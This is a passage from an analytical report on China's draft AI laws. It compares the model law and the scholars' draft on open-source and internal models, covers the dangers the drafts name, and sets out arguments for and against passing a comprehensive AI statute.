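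The developer must also sign a contract with those who build on its model, setting out how the model may be used, how risks will be handled and who is liable. A large lab could use this contract to pass most of the risk to smaller customers. Chen praised the model law for making this harder, because developers would have to help with explanations and risk assessments whatever their contracts said.

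Wang and colleagues write that the draft presumes developers of critical AI to be at fault, but Article 85 names only providers. A lab that trains a model and lets another company offer it would not face that presumption.

Article 90 exempts open-source models from joint liability. Article 95 already excludes "free and open-source AI" from the entire law, but the Article 90 exemption could still protect open-source models that are not free. The draft does not specify how the two provisions interact, or whether the duty to sign a contract applies to someone who only downloads a model.

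### A lab that gives its model away

A leading Chinese lab might post its newest model's weights online for anyone to download free. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, change it or remove its safeguards.

The scholars' draft probably would not apply to the release. Article 95's exemption for open-source AI has no limit on size or capability, so even a model far above the critical AI threshold would need no yearly assessment, emergency plan or report under Article 77. The main doubt is whether published weights count as "open-source", which the draft does not define. An article on Chinese labs' practice, *从代码开源到权重开放* (2026), argues that releasing weights departs from traditional open source and that the label no longer fits. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report in favour of openness, also acknowledges serious disagreement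 over the definition. If a court required the training data and code as well, a lab that published only its weights would lose the exemption.

The lab may also sell access to the same model through its own service. That service isn't free, so it would presumably fall under the law, while downloaded copies of the model circulated without any of the duties. A company selling a product based on a downloaded copy would have to assess the risks of a model it had not trained, with no right to the lab's help.

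Version 1.0 of the model law has no open-source exemption. It treats anyone who offers AI to the public as a provider, whether or not they charge, so a lab that releases an open-source model would have to file it even if regulators kept it off the negative list. The lab would also have duties under Article 43, some of which it could not perform, such as ending service to an offender who already has the weights. Under Article 34, a developer that finds an unresolved risk from the development stage must suspend the product or take it down. The lab could delete its download page but not other people's copies, and the draft doesn't specify whether deleting the page would be enough. Chen complained that some open-source developers are researchers who lack the resources for continuing compliance work.

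Current practice is closer to the scholars' draft. Posting a model on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face requires no filing, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), which reports research published in *Science*. The study's first author, Zhu Yue, helped draft version 3.0 of the model law. However, technical requirements described in Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* indirectly limit how such models can be used, by barring companies from offering the public in China a service, such as a chatbot, built on another company's unregistered foundation model.

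### A lab that keeps its model to itself

The interim measures on generative AI don't cover a lab's strongest model if the lab never releases it and instead uses it to write code and run experiments for its next model.

The model law covers development and use as well as provision, so Article 43 would apply from the start to an AI model used only inside a lab, subject to the law's odd definition of a developer. The outside body would have to supervise the work, and Article 33 would require security testing before the lab put the model into use. But a company has to file only when it provides a product or service, so the regulator might not know that the model existed. Only providers of listed products must let humans take over at any time, and regulators might not be able to list this model, since the negative list covers "products and services" and an internal research tool may be neither.

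The lab's obligations under the scholars' draft depend almost entirely on whether Article 95's exclusion for scientific research applies. The draft sets no clear boundary between research and product development, so the lab's work could be treated as either. If the exclusion did not apply, the lab would still not have to register, because that duty falls on providers, and its model might never count as critical AI because it has few users. Article 77 would then be the most useful provision. It binds developers whether or not they release anything, and it would require the lab to report its safety results directly to the state.

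### Changes in later versions of the model law

The drafters moved towards open source in later versions. Version 2.0 added detail on open source, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). Wang and colleagues also list a committee of ethics experts, duties for platform operators and tax benefits for spending on AI safety.

Version 3.0, dated 28 June 2025, kept the negative list. In their summary, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, the drafters Zhou, Cao and colleagues write that it offers incentives for open source, requires ethics review throughout an AI system's life and creates a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. In April 2025, MLex (2025) reported on an updated academic proposal, probably the same project, that would also clarify when developers of open-source foundation models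 may train on copyrighted work.

Version 3.0 also protects whistleblowers. That could help the regulator learn about the internal model, since an employee might be its only source. The summary does not mention the outside supervisory body. Legal 500 still describes the model law as including separate obligations for foundation models.

### Do existing rules already require this?

Existing rules cover only part of what the drafts would require. The filing and security assessment for public services resemble registration under the scholars' draft. Companies doing AI research that could influence public opinion must already have an ethics review committee, according to Law.asia's *Shape of China’s AI regulations and prospects*. Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence a Brave New World* (2025) describes further AI ethics measures that regulators proposed in 2025. An ethics committee could examine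 some of the same questions as the model law's outside body, but it is not the same as a standing, mainly external supervisor of one company's models.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is less like the drafts than it sounds. Article 20 sets out what the state will promote and strengthen, but does not order developers to assess anything. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) nevertheless describes the law as requiring AI ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments. The 2026–2030 plan calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, early warning and emergency response, but a plan creates no duties for a particular lab.

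### The dangers that the drafts name

Both drafts name discrimination, breaches of privacy, illegal content and harm to national security. The model law's test for the negative list would also cover theft of a model's weights. The scholars' draft mentions terrorists' use of AI only as a subject for international police cooperation. It leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission.

Neither draft mentions models that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, deceive their testers, or escape their developers' control. The provisions on human control and alignment are relevant to the last two risks but do not describe them. Jason Zhou saw the model law's articles on foundation models and human control as evidence that Chinese experts were moving closer to international views on frontier risks. Johanna Costigan, in the same forum, liked that the draft avoided doomsday talk and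 dealt with present problems. Costigan's reading fits most of the text better, because the special duties in Article 43 do not mention any danger specific to frontier models.

The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a government-backed guidance document, is more specific than the drafts. It names the spread of nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge and even AI self-awareness as risks, and its technical measures include kill switches, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Article 42 of the scholars' draft requires an assessment before release to cover bias, effects on the public interest and people's rights, security risks, ethics review and protective measures. A lab could address all of these without testing whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

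## Should China pass a comprehensive AI law, and when?

Few people in the Chinese debate oppose a national AI law outright. They disagree about when to pass one, how much it should contain, and whether amending existing laws would be enough. Several experts interviewed by Procuratorate Daily in October 2026 described the timing problem as a Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to regulate before anyone knows what harm it will do, but very hard to regulate by the time the harm is clear. Both sides can accept this description but differ over which stage China has reached.

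### Arguments for legislating soon

Li Shiliang, an NPC delegate who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, argued during the March 2026 session that China's AI rules were fragmented. In Global Times' *外媒关注中国高质量立法* (2026), Li described them as scattered across statutes and regulatory documents, most of which address a single problem. Li wanted a higher-level law to set common principles and divide powers and responsibilities, but recommended "steady" progress and told Procuratorate Daily that a comprehensive law was necessary "in the long run".

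The best reply comes from Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who favors repeatedly amending existing statutes as problems appear over passing a comprehensive law. Amendments would solve the problem of low legal rank, because they have the force of statute, but they would leave the rules as scattered as before.

Other advocates cite problems in the courts. Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls*, reported in June that experts thought the lack of a unified framework was hampering judges. But the main case in the article suggests that existing law can already handle a good deal. A financial technology company in Hangzhou told a worker who checked AI-generated answers that AI could replace him, and fired him when he refused a demotion and a pay cut. To justify the dismissal, the company had to show a "material change in objective circumstances",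 and the court ruled for the worker because saving money through AI was not such a change. Judges have more trouble where no statute provides a test, as with training AI on copyrighted work.

Companies' views are poorly documented, and most reach the public through scholars. Those interviewed by Caixin mentioned duplicated procedures, which the Zhejiang University draft tries to reduce, and the burden on small and medium-sized firms. These complaints about the present rules do not show that companies want a statute. A new law could merge the procedures if it repealed the old ones, or add another layer if it did not.

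Yao Xu, who runs an AI governance centre at Fudan University, argued in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that clear rules reduce uncertainty for business and so promote innovation. Yet Yao opposes an all-encompassing law. Reducing uncertainty is a reason for clear rules in any form, including better ministry rules.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made the most urgent appeal. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wrote in a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration that AI was outpacing laws, ethical standards and governance. He warned that AI made it cheaper to find weaknesses in computer systems and spread political rumours, and that Chinese users were leaking sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products. He wanted faster progress on "specific laws and regulations"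 covering AI research, development, application and oversight.

Chen's wording leaves open whether he wants a single statute. The government could carry out several of his other proposals without one, including a platform for monitoring AI risks and closer coordination between departments. Still, he wants the law to cover research and development, which the current rules on public services mostly do not cover.

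Some company executives share his concern about cyberattacks. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned in March that AI could escape human control, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of its competitor 360, warned of "hacker agents". Both called for more use of AI in cyber defence, which their companies sell. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that Zong Qiang of China Telecom went further and proposed dedicated legislation.

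### Arguments for waiting

The fullest case for waiting is in a Legal Daily interview, published on 3 July 2026, with Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school. Zhi wanted China to continue with rules for particular fields and pass a unified law when conditions were right. He argued that small, quick rules had worked so far, and that AI's uses differed so much between industries that a general law might contain only vague principles. He also said that court cases and local experiments would provide evidence for drafting a better national law later.

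Zhi's conditions require legislators to understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the present rules and supervision work in practice before they pass a comprehensive law. These conditions are sensible, but Zhi set no test for when legislators would know enough. Since AI keeps changing, someone who wanted to delay the law could say every year that legislators did not yet understand how AI develops.

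For the next three to five years, he recommended:

- freeing up the flow of data, algorithms and computing power, with rules on the lawful use of training data and on who owns data and profits from it;
- improving the filing and assessment systems that he wants to move to a higher level of law;
- dividing liability between developers, providers and users, with better remedies for people harmed;
- connecting Chinese legislation with international AI governance.

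The second and third items are also central to the academic drafts, so Zhi agrees with the drafters about much of what China needs. He disagrees mainly about whether to put it in one law now. His three to five years is the time he allots to this work, not a forecast of when a comprehensive law will pass.

Dai put more weight on a general framework. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) combined excerpts from the two scholars' answers without naming the speakers, so English readers could easily miss this difference.

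Many participants cite the speed of AI development but draw opposite conclusions from it. Yao thought that a hasty law would fall behind the technology and have little effect. A Wuhan University team, in *全球人工智能治理的立法观察* (2026), also found that law lagged behind technology, and recommended more agile tools such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. Chen saw the same lag as a reason to legislate faster. A statute can partly address the problem by fixing duties and powers while leaving technical thresholds to regulations, which are easier to change. However, its basic categories would still be hard to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

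Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University warned against letting "risk anxiety" drive legislation. Sun (2026), in *中國人工智能立法*, argued that people imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence arriving together, although several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them is alone. This is correct, but it is a weak argument against a broad law, because a law can address several risks without assuming they will occur together. Sun objects to building a statute around a list of risks, not to having a statute.

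The argument about competition with the United States is less clear. Yao said that the EU has fallen behind in the digital economy since its data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, while competition between China and the United States has grown fiercer. This is weak evidence that early regulation makes a country lose its lead, because Europe already had few large internet platforms before the GDPR. China's own Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021 and did not stop Chinese companies from building leading open models. Chen, who called AI a "strategic battleground", saw competition as a reason to strengthen security as well as to promote development.

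### What local laws can test

He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, told Global Times in March that local governments could legislate first and the country could learn from them. Shenzhen and Shanghai had already passed AI promotion regulations in 2022, and many more places followed in 2026. By mid-October, drafts from Jiangsu province, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first reading, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), from the state news magazine Liaowang.

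These drafts contain duties, although their titles refer to promoting the industry. Jiangsu would make AI providers in fields such as healthcare, finance and justice explain algorithmic decisions to people whose interests they affect. Hangzhou would act against companies that use AI as an excuse for bad-faith layoffs. Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of new technology whose risks are uncertain.

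Zhang Linghan, who led the writing of the scholars' draft, told Liaowang that local laws were a way to explore options for national legislation and that their results were worth looking forward to. This fits the gradual approach better than a demand for immediate action, though it does not mean that Zhang has given up on a national law. Zhou Hui's team has kept revising the model law, a full statute. His 2024 criticism of how foundation-model companies govern themselves supports outside rules but not a particular date for them.

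Local experiments will reveal more about subsidies and sandboxes than about the most contested parts of the drafts, because cities that want to attract AI companies are unlikely to try out a strict permit system. Cities also cannot change national law. Meiri Shangbao's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026) reports that Hangzhou's draft proposes a flexible approach that would "moderately" widen fair use of copyrighted training data. Even if city regulators chose to be lenient, a copyright owner could still sue.

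The officials and experts whom Liaowang interviewed accepted this. They wanted national law to cover liability, citizens' rights, governance across regions and international rules. They also wanted it to settle the intellectual property rules for training data and to state that AI has no legal personality, so that responsibility always falls on people.

### A short framework law

Dai's proposal lies between a detailed code and continued reliance on separate rules. The first part of his framework would direct everyone in the industry to certain values and interests. The second would set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. It could help with the overlap between regulators if it also limited the powers of existing agencies, as Mingli Shi urged for the model law.

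Liu Yanhong, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Procuratorate Daily that China should choose "coordinated" legislation over either a unified law or a dispersed set of rules. Liu argued that a unified law would not suit such a fast-growing industry, and that separate rules could not deal with AI's risks as a whole. Coordinated legislation would include graded supervision and a mechanism for departments to manage risks together. The proposal leaves open which rules would go into a statute.

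A promotion law would be the easiest version to pass, because companies would have little reason to resist it. It would commit the state to supporting research, computing power and data, and might add some general safety principles. But it would mostly direct officials, and it could use up the political effort available for AI legislation without settling who is liable for harm or who checks dangerous models. A short law that gives a regulator clear powers would be more useful but also more controversial.

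### How the EU's AI Act enters the debate

Chinese opponents of early legislation cite the EU's AI Act as a warning. Yao called it a "cautionary example" because its rules for high-risk uses were still causing problems and would be extremely difficult to adjust. The magazine that interviewed him added that the EU had proposed looser rules on training data in 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Sun criticised the Act for classifying AI mainly by field of use and effects on rights, which he thought could overregulate immature systems and underregulate highly autonomous ones.

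Neither Yao nor Sun wanted to ignore Europe entirely. Yao thought its grading of risks was worth trying, and Sun advised against simply following the United States in favouring innovation. The EU's difficulties are a good reason not to impose detailed duties before the standards exist. The model law could repeat that mistake, because its negative list has not been written. The same difficulties are a much weaker reason to avoid a short framework law or a statute whose duties start in stages.

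### What the piecemeal route has produced

China's record since January 2026 is a better test than Europe's. It begins with Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law. Cowhig (2026) translated the article and a commentary on it by Zou Xuegeng, a Beijing law professor, in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. The article's first paragraph commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision".

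Zou writes that the amendment turned scattered governance experience into statute. This is true of the principles, and ministries can now cite a law when they write rules on AI risk. But Article 20 works much like a one-paragraph promotion law, because it places no duties on developers.

The second result is a bill to revise the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Standing Committee took up on 25 August, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The bill has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles. The sectoral approach is at its strongest here, because driverless cars raise specific questions about roads, drivers and accidents, and a ministry already responsible for traffic could draft the answers. General-purpose models have no equivalent ministry, since the same model may be used to write software, advise patients and answer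 schoolchildren's questions.

The third is the Supreme People's Court's opinion of 7 September on AI disputes. As Shen Weixing explained to CCTV News, creating a digital double of someone requires that person's authorisation. Courts can issue an injunction against an ongoing or imminent violation without waiting for a lawsuit to end. The Civil Code already provided for such injunctions, and the opinion clarifies how to use them in cases involving AI.

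China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) says the driver, manufacturer and seller share liability for accidents involving driver-assistance systems. The fuller Chinese account adds that each pays according to its responsibility, and that they pay equal shares only if a court cannot tell their responsibilities apart, so a manufacturer that did nothing wrong would not automatically owe a third.

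A People's Daily Online commentary, *最高法意见划出边界，助力AI跑得更快、更稳* (2026), credits the Supreme People's Court's opinion with filling gaps in liability for AI. The opinion gives judges a common approach, but it is guidance on applying existing law and ranks below a formal judicial interpretation. It also applies only after someone has been harmed and has sued, so a court cannot use it to require a lab to test a model before release.

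| Question | Result so far | Still unsettled | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a person's face or voice | Authorisation required; injunctions available | Mainly enforcement | Existing law |
| Accidents with driver assistance | Liability divided by responsibility | Rules for fully driverless cars | The road traffic bill |
| Harm from an AI system's mistake | Liability depends on fault | Whether the company must prove it was not at fault | A statute, which could be a Civil Code amendment |
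| Training on copyrighted work | General ban on infringement | Whether there is an exception for training | A statute or State Council regulation |
| Testing powerful models before use | State promises stronger risk assessment | Any specific duty on the developer | A statute or State Council regulation |
| Overlapping regulators | No general solution | Who leads, and who settles disputes | A State Council decision or a statute |

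Only one item in the table strictly requires a statute, and even there an amendment to the Civil Code would be enough. Creating new crimes would also require one. The Copyright Law allows the State Council to add exceptions by regulation. The legal case for a *comprehensive* law is therefore weaker than its supporters often imply. Their practical argument is better. After more than three years of separate measures, nobody has used these other powers to impose testing duties on developers of the strongest models, and a single law would force the government to decide who is responsible for them.

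### Why the government has moved slowly

Officials have given few explicit reasons. The clearest came from Xu Anbiao, a Standing Committee member who also sits on the NPC committee that examines bills. On 9 March he told Global Times that work on AI legislation was continuing, but that "at which level" and "in what form" to legislate still needed study. He called this a global problem that requires a balance between regulating the industry and promoting it.

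In April, MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported on a journal article that Wang Hongyu had developed from a 2024 speech. Wang is a division chief in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which does much of the Standing Committee's drafting and review. The MLex report described new priorities but also continuity with earlier policy thinking. One official's article is not the Commission's position. A "tailored" approach could also mean a carefully limited statute or several separate ones.

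The courts also appear cautious. Shen said the greatest controversy in drafting the September opinion was the fear that rules would hold back technology and industry. That opinion mostly explains existing law, so a statute with permits and large fines would presumably cause more worry.

Other explanations are analysts' inferences. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points to the plan's call for "trigger-based regulation" in emerging industries. On her reading, the state lets a technology develop and often puts off sweeping laws until problems become visible and politically important. She also notes that sudden regulation can frighten investors, as China's earlier crackdown on technology companies did. Her explanation fits the history of China's AI rules well, but the plan does not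 give it as the reason China lacks a comprehensive AI law.

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* judged in March that a comprehensive law did not look imminent and that further AI clauses in existing laws were more likely. The Cybersecurity Law amendment and, later, the road traffic bill supported that view. However, the newsletter appeared two months before the State Council called for "comprehensive legislation" and eight months before the NDRC promised to speed up a "foundational" law. In early November, Liu Taizong of the Supreme People's Procuratorate also told a forum that prosecutors would work with legislators to advance frameworks "such as the AI law" (China Daily, *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth*, 2026).
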